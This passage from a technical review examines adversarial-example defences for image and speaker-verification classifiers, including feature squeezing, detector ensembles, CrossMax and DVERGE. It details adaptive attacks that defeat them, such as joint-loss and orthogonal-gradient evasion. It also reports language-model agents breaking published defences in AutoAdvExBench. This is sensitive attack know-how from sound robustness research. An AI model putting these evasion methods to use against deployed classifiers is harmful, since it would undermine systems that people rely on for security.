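- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, so a single altered pixel usually disappears.

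Rounding removes faint changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The two should therefore cover each other's gaps. The system runs the classifier on the original, rounded and smoothed images, which gives three sets of probabilities $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and computes the score

$$S(x) = \max_{i,j} \|P_i - P_j\|_1$$

The score is 0 if all three sets of probabilities are identical and 2 if two of them put all their probability on different classes. The system rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. In tests on early attacks that ignored the defence, it classified 99.74% of the images correctly as adversarial or legitimate. Half of the images were adversarial.

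He et al. first attacked each squeezer alone, looking for images that still fooled the classifier after squeezing. To attack smoothing, they added a median filter to the network and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack as usual. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so they ran the attack on the classifier without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled it, and repeated the search from random starting points.

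To beat the full detector, they followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images together, then kept only the results that scored below 0.3076 when the rounded image was included. That threshold had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

| Defence | Average distortion on MNIST | Average distortion on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
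| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour-depth reduction alone (to 1 bit and 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, combined in the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling the stronger of its two defences alone. Most of the protection came from rounding, which suits MNIST because its images are already nearly black and white. Smoothing contributed little. With a larger, 5-by-5 filter, the average distortion needed fell to 0.612, less than half of what the undefended classifier required.

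On CIFAR-10, beating the combination took 36% less distortion than beating rounding alone, even though nearly every image that beats the combination also beats rounding. An adversarial image that passes the detector gets nearly the same probabilities with and without rounding, so the classifier will usually mislabel the rounded copy too. The figure of 0.945 for rounding alone must therefore be too high, probably because the attack on rounding depended on luck and missed smaller changes. He et al. conclude that the combination isn't always stronger than its best part. A safer conclusion is that rounding was weaker than it looked, and that the CIFAR-10 figures don't show how much smoothing added.

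The detector itself did badly on CIFAR-10. On average, it rated the adversarial images as less suspicious than the untouched originals, with scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively.

### Specialists and a generalist

The second combination, specialists+1, comes from Abbasi and Gagné. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, they found the wrong labels that the fast gradient sign method most often produces, then trained one specialist network on those classes and another on the remaining classes. A generalist network trained on all ten digits brings the total to 21.

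If the generalist and every specialist that covers its chosen class agree, the system outputs that class. Otherwise the majority decides, and a low share of the vote suggests the image may be adversarial. Abbasi and Gagné expected that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

He and colleagues chose a wrong label $t$ at random and added up the losses of every network able to output it:

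$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\, t \in U_j} J(F_j(x'), t)$$

Here $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $F_j$ covers, and $J$ is small when the network favours $t$. Each pair of specialists splits the ten classes, so exactly one of each pair covers $t$, and the attacker has to make ten specialists and the generalist classify the image as $t$. For every image, the attack made all these networks agree on the wrong label, with an average distortion of 2.50.

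This is 81% more than the 1.38 for an undefended classifier, but the comparison probably overstates the defence's benefit. The 1.38 appears to come from untargeted attacks, which are easier than attacks with a random target. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on undefended MNIST classifiers needed an average of 1.64 to 2.05, depending on the network. Against those figures, the increase is 22% to 52%.

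The specialists were also least effective against the mistakes they were designed around. For the 33 images whose target was a common confusion, the average distortion was only 1.86. Philippon and Gagné (2023) write in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They use adversarial training to strengthen their own ensemble, which is based on error-correcting codes.

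### Three detectors in one function

Feature squeezing and specialists+1 combine parts designed to work together. For their third test, on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues instead combined three detectors from Carlini and Wagner's ten-detector study, each by a different research group: Gong, Wang and Ku's separate network, Metzen and colleagues' branch network, and Feinman and colleagues' kernel-density detector. The system rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

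Carlini and Wagner had already merged a classifier with one detector by adding an extra class for "adversarial". The same construction handles several detectors if it uses the highest of their logits:

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x), \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_i F(x)_i$$

The first $N$ outputs of $G$ are the classifier's ordinary logits. Suppose the highest of these is 10 and the detectors' logits are −2, −0.5 and 0.3. The third detector flags the image and the extra class scores 13, so $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the attacker lowers the third detector's logit to −0.4, the extra class drops to 6 and $G$ assigns the image to an ordinary class.

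An ordinary attack on $G$, aimed at one of the first $N$ classes, therefore optimises against the classifier and all three detectors at once. A fourth detector would only add another number to the maximum.

This attack raised the average distortion by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. In the ten-detector study, evading Metzen and colleagues' detector alone had raised it by about a third. The extra detectors seem to have required some additional distortion, though the two experiments used different networks.

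Warren He and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples made to evade one detector were already evading the others, so they attacked each detector separately and tested the resulting examples on the other two.

| Detector attacked | Also fools Gong's | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong's | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | – |

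Of the images built to evade Metzen's detector, Gong's detector caught 49% and Feinman's caught 8%. The share that fooled both was therefore between 43%, if the two never caught the same image, and 51%, if Gong's caught every image that Feinman's did. An attacker who knew only of Metzen's detector would have got that share past all three without further work. The share depends heavily on which detector the attacker starts from, and is 39% to 43% starting from Gong's and at most 18% starting from Feinman's.

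### What the extra distortion is worth

A defender could reply that making the attacker distort the image 60% or 80% more is still a gain. The third premise is only that attacks become harder, and in most of these tests they did.

He and colleagues answer that the changes remained imperceptible. This is convincing for the three detectors, because a distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 0.3% of its range, less than one step in an 8-bit image file. It is less convincing on MNIST, where a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 black pixels white. A person would notice that change but would probably still recognise the digit, which is enough for many attackers.

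A single good defence can resist larger distortions than the three detectors combined. Later adversarially trained classifiers correctly label nearly 79% of CIFAR-10 images under attacks with an $L_2$ distortion of up to 0.5, which is almost three times the average distortion that defeated all three detectors.

### Orthogonal gradients

Folding everything into one function doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why detectors often look stronger than they are. An attacker with a fixed distortion budget who faces only a classifier can push its loss in the right direction and clip the result to the budget. A detector adds a second condition, and attackers usually combine the two in a weighted sum:

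$$\mathcal{L}(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss for the target label $t$, and $g$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack fools the classifier but sets off the detector. If $\lambda$ is too large, the image easily passes the detector but keeps its correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attack has used its perturbation budget on a condition it had already met. The best $\lambda$ may also change during the search, so a fixed value may not work throughout.

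The joint loss that broke MagNet avoids some of this waste, because each term stops affecting the search once the image meets that term's condition. The attacker still has to balance the terms.

Bryniarski and colleagues' first solution, selective gradient descent, removes $\lambda$. At each step, the attack reduces the classifier's loss if the classifier does not give the target label, and reduces the detector's score if it does.

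This can go back and forth without getting anywhere if each step undoes the one before. Their second solution removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. Write $a$ for the gradient of the classifier's loss and $b$ for the gradient of the detector's score. The attack moves against one of

$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|_2^2}\, b \qquad \text{or} \qquad b_\perp = b - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2^2}\, a$$

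depending on which condition it is working on. (The printed formula has the projections the other way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

For example, let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A small step against $a$ raises the detector's score by 0.8 for every unit it lowers the classifier's loss. The corrected direction, $a_\perp = (0.36, 0.48)$, is at right angles to $b$, so a small step against it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged while still lowering the classifier's loss.

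They tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table shows how often a targeted attack succeeded with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, when the detector wrongly rejected 5% of natural images.

| Detector | Best attack in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots: plants decoy weaknesses in the classifier and flags images that exploit them | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
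| Dense Layer Analysis: a second network reads the classifier's hidden activations | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency: compares the classifier with a copy that applies a wavelet transform to the image | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Steganalysis: looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 99% |

At the more usual limit of 8/255, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the images evaded their systems. Bryniarski's team replaced the steganalysis detector's final classifier with a small neural network, so the result for that detector doesn't cover its original design.

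The orthogonal method did much worse than the selective one on Dense Layer Analysis. This may be because, when two gradients agree, it also discards the part they share, which would have helped with both conditions. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using the method without adapting it to the defence.

Each of these systems had only one detector, but the same idea suggests why adding more may not help much. An attacker who avoids disturbing ten detectors gives up at most ten of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. The remaining directions should be enough to fool the classifier, unless the direction that fools it lies mostly within those ten.

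Defenders can include these attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector against attacks that use joint losses or orthogonal gradients, much as adversarial training does for a classifier. By Tramèr's argument, making a detector robust to perturbations of a given size should be nearly as hard as making a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

### Seventy-two weak defences

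In two of their three tests, He and colleagues combined only a few defences. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* that a larger collection might do better. (This is Ying Meng, not Dongyu Meng, who designed MagNet.) They built 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each weak defence alters the image in one way, such as rotating, blurring or compressing it, and passes the result to a classifier trained on images altered in the same way. The system then takes a vote or averages the outputs.

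They tested it on CIFAR-100 against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Attacker | Weak defences | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows only the undefended classifier | 22 | Fewer errors than adversarial training or randomised smoothing in most tests, and within 2 to 4 points of the better one in the rest |
| Trains a surrogate on the system's answers | 12 | With a stronger attack, 60% of adversarial examples transferred, compared with 72% for an undefended classifier |
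| Sends up to 5,000 queries and sees only labels | 12 | Adversarial examples were 1.4 to 16 times as far from the original as for an undefended classifier |
| Knows everything | 22 | Between 7.4% and 71.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the distortion allowed |

The attack in the last row is greedy. It picks a member of the ensemble that still labels the image correctly, adds a fast-gradient-sign change aimed at that member, and checks which members the new image fools. It repeats these steps until it has fooled enough members or reached a distortion limit, which is a fraction of the original image's $L_2$ norm. At a limit of 0.05, the attack took less than two seconds per image and succeeded 7.4% of the time. At 0.275, it took 34 seconds, fooled an average of 18 of the 22 members and succeeded 71.8% of the time.

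Meng and colleagues emphasise how long the attack takes. It took 170 times as long as one that ignored the defence, and about ten minutes per image on MNIST with all 72 members. But an attacker who needs only one image can easily wait ten minutes. The defender has to run 22 or 72 classifiers on every input, including the natural ones.

Their second point, that the successful images were heavily distorted, is stronger, but a crude attack also produces heavy distortion. This attack took single large steps against one member at a time, whereas He and colleagues minimised one loss over all the relevant networks. Meng and colleagues also report that an added detector caught 89.8% of the white-box images on MNIST, but the attack was not designed to evade that detector. They had adapted it from the published code of Feinman, whose kernel-density detector is one of the three that He and colleagues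 evaded at once.

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested the same 72 transformations on MNIST with new attacks. They separated the 14 that are reversible, such as shifts, flips and quarter-turns, from the 58 that lose information, such as blurring and compression. With a reversible transformation, an attacker can alter the transformed image and then undo the transformation.

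The reversible group resisted attacks poorly. Adversarial examples built on one member by projected gradient descent fooled another member about 60% of the time. Attacking a single member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average. DeepFool barely affected the ensemble when it targeted one member, but combining the perturbations it computed for each member reduced accuracy to about 20%.

Ensembles of irreversible transformations were about 50% accurate under projected gradient descent, and adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness came from the transformations rather than their number. Meng and colleagues had found that the error rate of the worst of five random ensembles fell from 50% to 26% under one attack as ensemble size grew from 2 members to 14. The two findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first dozen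 or so members.

The 50% is probably too high as well. Liao and colleagues tested the irreversible group only with transferred attacks, because they couldn't map the changes back to the original image. But an irreversible transformation can still have a usable gradient. Blurring, for example, destroys detail, yet an attacker can compute exactly how each blurred pixel depends on the original ones. For steps with no useful gradient, an attacker can use Athalye and colleagues' approximation.

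### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent design gets its ensemble from a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, stack several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each. They also attach a small classifier to many of the network's layers and combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
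2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the second- or third-highest score across the layers, and output the class for which this is highest.

Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (0, 9), (3, 0) and (3, 0), where an attack has fooled only the first layer. A plain average gives "dog" 3 and "cat" 2, so "dog" wins. After the subtractions, the scores are (−9, 0), (0, −3) and (0, −3). The second-highest score across the layers is 0 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", so "cat" wins, and an attacker has to fool several layers to change the answer.

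Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They had two reasons to think obfuscated gradients weren't responsible. Attacks on the model produced patterns that looked like the target class, and replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average didn't greatly reduce robustness in a lightly adversarially trained version. The second result is weak evidence, because adversarial training could have made the layers robust by itself.

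In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the defence's original evaluation. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found adversarial examples for only 60% of the images. They then built a stronger attack one piece at a time, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

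| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
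| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the steps that Zhang and colleagues added, removing CrossMax while building the adversarial images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most, by 21 points. They then tested those images on the full defence. This worked better than attacking the full defence directly, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradients. The tests used 100 images per dataset, so each figure could be off by several points. For comparison, the best adversarially trained classifier in the DiffPure comparison was 63% accurate on CIFAR-10 at the same limit.

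An earlier version of this re-evaluation wrongly put the accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and that each round limited the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected figures. They now save the adversarial images and check them with a separate program.

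Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers. The 13.8% is for a different model, and both figures are far below 48%.

He also argues that some of the successful attacks are not really mistakes. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same classes as the model, a road for an altered house and a mountain for an altered sea. A change that alters what people see breaks the assumption behind the distortion limit. But two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial images looked like the target class.

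Zhang and colleagues broke the defence using existing techniques. They say that breaking a defence now mainly means applying known methods carefully until the defence fails or no methods are left to try.

### Two-stage purification of speech

Combining stages can also make a system easier to attack. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that check whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. Their main system had an equal error rate of 1.25% without an attack.

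AudioPure, an existing purifier, applies DiffPure's method to sound recordings, adding noise and then removing it. Bai and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the noise, and used it both alone and followed by a denoiser. The table shows equal error rates under a 50-step iterated gradient-sign attack. In the last column, the attacker computes gradients through the whole defended system.

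| Defence | Attack ignores the defence | Attack adapts to the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.35% | – |
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise alone | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, then AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35% | 11.95% |
| Learned noise, then a denoiser trained to remove it | 5.45% | 20.60% |

Neither combination beat AudioPure or learned noise alone under the adaptive attack. With 4,000 pairs of recordings in the test, the differences among the first three defences are small enough to be due to chance, but the 20.60% is clearly worse. This is probably because the noise masks the attack, so a denoiser that removes the noise well also uncovers some of the attack. Bai and colleagues had already found that adding noise provides nearly all of AudioPure's robustness.

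Each of these combinations has one noising stage and one denoising stage, rather than two complete purifiers in a row. The adaptive test used only one attack method and one speaker-verification network. Bai and colleagues added the second stage mainly to improve the sound, and the specially trained denoiser did that very well.

### The cost of the attacker's labour

Distortion and computing time don't measure the expert work an attack requires. An attacker has to read the defence's code, get it running, and design a loss function that covers every part. Combining defences increases this work even if it barely increases the distortion needed.

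AI agents may make it cheap to attack defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. They counted a defence as broken if the agent reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on natural images. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single agent on the published code, breaking 11 of the 51 implementations. It broke 13 of the exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

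In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest group of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises.

Many of the failures had little to do with security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 published defences running in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. Combining several defences gives an agent more awkward code to handle, but that protects the system only while agents struggle with such code.

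These scores are for models from early 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a related field, the blog post *AI Agent Research* describes a March 2026 experiment in which an AI agent developed attacks on language models that outperformed all the published methods they were compared with.

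## Whether different defences fail on the same inputs

Every combination relies on one defence stopping attacks that another misses. The evidence that this happens is mixed. In a test by He and colleagues, attacks on one detector evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, while Rathbun and colleagues found pairs of defences between which attacks rarely transferred. Other researchers have studied why defences fail on the same inputs and tried to train them not to.

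### Gradient similarity

The gradient similarity of two networks $F$ and $G$, which Adam and colleagues found to track transfer closely, is the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

It is 1 if the gradients are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Take an image with only two pixels and suppose that $F$'s gradient is (1, 0). An attacker who moves the image by 0.1 in that direction raises $F$'s loss by about 0.1. The effect on $G$ depends on the similarity:

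| $G$'s gradient | Similarity | Change in $G$'s loss if the attacker aims at $F$ | Change in both losses if the attacker aims midway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +0.080 | +0.095 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | +0.071 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.080 | +0.032 |

When two networks' gradients are nearly parallel, an attack on one network does almost as much damage to the other. Even if the gradients are perpendicular, an attacker who knows both networks can perturb the input in a direction midway between the gradients and still get 71% of the full effect on each network.

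Small differences in gradient similarity can greatly affect how well attacks transfer between networks. *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness* (2019) reports attacks transferred from a surrogate to networks that encoded their class labels in different ways. Under attack, a network whose gradients had a correlation of 0.15 with the surrogate's was 43.4% accurate, and one with a correlation of 0.02 was 88.7% accurate. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.02, so the second network's gradients were practically unrelated to the surrogate's.

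### Disagreeing about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, designed the Ensemble Diversity defence, also known as adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). They wanted every network to give the right answer, so they made the networks differ only about the wrong ones. For each of $K$ networks, they take the probabilities of the wrong classes and scale them to form a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}$, the diversity is

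$$\text{ED} = \det(\tilde{M}^\top \tilde{M})$$

This is 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical. Training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_k - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\bar{F}) - \beta \log(\text{ED})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the usual loss of network $k$ and $\mathcal{H}(\bar{F})$ is the entropy of the average prediction. The entropy term stops the networks from becoming completely confident. Pang and colleagues prove that without it the best solution gives the true class 100%, which leaves the diversity term nothing to work on. With three networks and ten classes, the ideal is for each network to spread its remaining probability over three wrong classes of its own. Shown a dog, one network might give 10% each to car, frog and ship, and another might give 10% each to plane, truck and cat.

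On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, ADP raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 23.4% to 48.4%. Attacks by Tramèr and colleagues later cut this to 0%. They had been suspicious of ADP partly because it appeared more robust than adversarial training at a limit of 0.02.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that 60% to 70% of attacks still transferred between ADP's networks, probably because ADP's penalty applies to the networks' outputs on natural images and doesn't control how those outputs change when someone alters the image. Two networks can favour different wrong classes for a photograph of a dog and still both switch to "cat" after the same small change.

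### DVERGE

Yang and colleagues' own method trains each network on the weaknesses of the others:

1. Pick two training images, such as a dog $x$ and a ship $x_s$.
2. Alter the ship slightly until a hidden layer $l$ of network $j$ responds to it much as it does to the dog:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

3. Train all the other networks to classify the altered image as a ship.
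4. Do the same for the weaknesses of each network in turn, and repeat with new images.

People still see a ship, but network $j$ tends to classify the image as a dog. Adversarial training would correct this mistake in network $j$. DVERGE allows network $j$ to keep the weakness as long as the other networks don't share it, which reduces accuracy on natural images less than adversarial training does.

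In an ensemble of three networks, only 3% to 6% of successful attacks on one network fooled another. Yang and colleagues then tested ensembles of eight networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.03, or about 8/255. In the transfer tests, they counted an image as correctly classified only if the ensemble classified all 30 attacked versions of it correctly.

| Training | Natural images | Attacks built on ordinary ensembles | Attacks built on ensembles trained the same way | White-box attack |
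| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| Both | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

A DVERGE ensemble was half as accurate against attacks crafted on surrogates trained with DVERGE as against attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates. Separately trained DVERGE ensembles therefore have similar weaknesses, even if the networks within each one do not.

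The white-box attack, which targeted the whole ensemble, succeeded on nearly 90% of the images. The networks therefore failed on some of the same inputs, but an attack on a single network rarely produced them.

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training also lowered white-box accuracy by 8 points. Yang and colleagues think the networks have limited capacity, so learning diverse but fragile features leaves less room for robust ones.

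### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced a more direct method, which penalises gradient similarity during training and which later papers call GAL. When Yang and colleagues tested it on three networks, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of them.

*TRS* (2021) explains how two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still make nearly the same mistakes. Suppose an image has two pixels, $u$ and $v$, and let $z(u)$ be a fine zigzag that rises and falls at 45 degrees between $-h$ and $h$. Network $F$ has loss $v - z(u)$, network $G$ has loss $v + z(u)$, and each gives the wrong label when its loss is positive. Where the zigzag rises, the gradients are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Where it falls, they swap. The gradients are perpendicular everywhere except at the corners,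 so their similarity is 0, yet both networks mislabel every image with $v$ above $h$. If $h$ is tiny, an attacker who fools one network will almost always fool the other.

The example works because the gradients change direction abruptly. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x_1,y) - \nabla_x \ell_F(x_2,y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

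The zigzag networks do not meet this condition for any $\beta$. If $\beta$ is small, gradients that are perpendicular at the original image stay nearly perpendicular at every image the attacker can reach.

*TRS* proves an upper limit on how often an attack with $L_2$ distortion up to $\epsilon$ can make two smooth networks both output a chosen wrong label:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

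Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on natural images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either network has for the wrong label on any natural image, $B$ is the largest gradient size and $\bar{S}$ is the highest gradient similarity on any image. The square root is the share of the full effect that an attacker gets by aiming midway between the two gradients.

Suppose $\xi_F + \xi_G = 0.1$, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\epsilon B = 2$. With $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, reducing $\bar{S}$ from 1 to 0 lowers the limit from 20% to 9%. But if the networks are less smooth, so that $\beta\epsilon^2 = 1.5$, the limit is over 100% even with perpendicular gradients and therefore rules out no transfer rate. Because $\bar{S}$, $B$ and $\beta$ are worst cases over all images, the theorem is more useful for identifying which factors affect transfer than for predicting actual transfer rates.

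The training method adds a penalty for every pair of networks:

$$\lambda_a\,|S| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\ell_G\|_2\Big)$$

The first term pushes the gradients closer to perpendicular. It uses the absolute value because networks with opposite gradients would contradict each other. The second term finds the point near each training image where the gradients are largest and shrinks them there, as a practical substitute for limiting $\beta$. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with 50 steps of projected gradient descent.

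| Training | $L_\infty$ limit 0.01 | $L_\infty$ limit 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS without the second term | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Penalising similarity alone achieved nothing (fourth row), which supports the theory. However, smaller gradients also make each individual network harder to fool, so part of the gain may not come from diversity. TRS is still far weaker than adversarial training. Yang and colleagues' ensemble of three adversarially trained networks was 59.2% accurate under a similar attack at 0.02.

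The TRS figures may also be too high. Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* that leading attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer, and proposed an attack that changes the weight given to each network. Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran their ARC attack on ADP and TRS ensembles that pick one network at random. None of the individual networks was robust, and ARC beat the standard attack on both, by a large margin on TRS, as it had on DVERGE.

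### Defences that share weaknesses

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 study by Hanrui Wang and colleagues, measures how much vulnerabilities overlap between defences that different research groups designed separately. In what Wang and colleagues call a transfer-only attack, the attacker has full access to one surrogate system but cannot inspect or query the target.

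They first argue that the usual tests exaggerate transfer. Many papers allow untargeted attacks with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, which can damage an image enough to confuse almost any classifier. At that limit, simple attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time. The same method fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time when it used an adversarially trained vision transformer as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues therefore made four changes:

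- Their main test limits changes to 4/255.
- A further test at 16/255 requires a chosen wrong label, which general damage to the image seldom produces.
- They compare networks of the same design with and without adversarial training, to see whether a shared design explains transfer.
- They use only images that every system classified correctly before the attack.

The best published transfer attack had fooled ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time under the usual rules. After these changes, it succeeded 14.3% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and 11.7% of the time when it had to produce a chosen label with a limit of 16/255. A shared architecture didn't explain transfer either. Simple attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

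#### Sensitivity maps

Gradient similarity is hard to compute for purifiers that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, or that act randomly. Wang and colleagues instead add five random noise patterns to an image and record how each value in the purified image changes. They label a value 0 if it hardly changes, −1 if it always moves in the same direction regardless of the noise's direction, and +1 otherwise. They consider only the +1 locations useful to an attacker. For classifiers, each label is the sign of the gradient, or 0 if the gradient is very small. The similarity of two defences is the cosine between their label maps.

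Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity, but this is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, and the attack results are better evidence. The cosine also counts agreement at the −1 locations, where the purifiers suppress attacks. Suppose two maps of 100 locations both have −1 at 80 of them, and each map has +1 at ten locations where the other has −1. Their similarity is 0.6, even though they have no sensitive location in common.

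#### One purifier against eight others

The surrogate was a diffusion purifier shortened to three denoising steps, placed in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. The attack ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging each gradient over five random draws, and took 2.3 minutes per image. The eight targets used the same ResNet-50 with other purifiers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at 4/255.

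| Target purifier | Attack built on no purifier | Attack built on a Gaussian filter | Attack built on the diffusion purifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter with noise | 32.8% | 100% (same purifier) | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 39.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 54.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 7.8% | 58.0% |
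| DCDefense | 6.0% | 10.6% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 16.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4% for the last column, but that includes the undefended classifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers and 73% for the five diffusion purifiers. A few percentage points may be ordinary errors, because the purifiers are listed as only 87% to 98% accurate on unattacked images, but the overlap is still large. In the stricter targeted test at 16/255, the attack produced the chosen label about 81% of the time across the eight purifiers, which general damage cannot explain.

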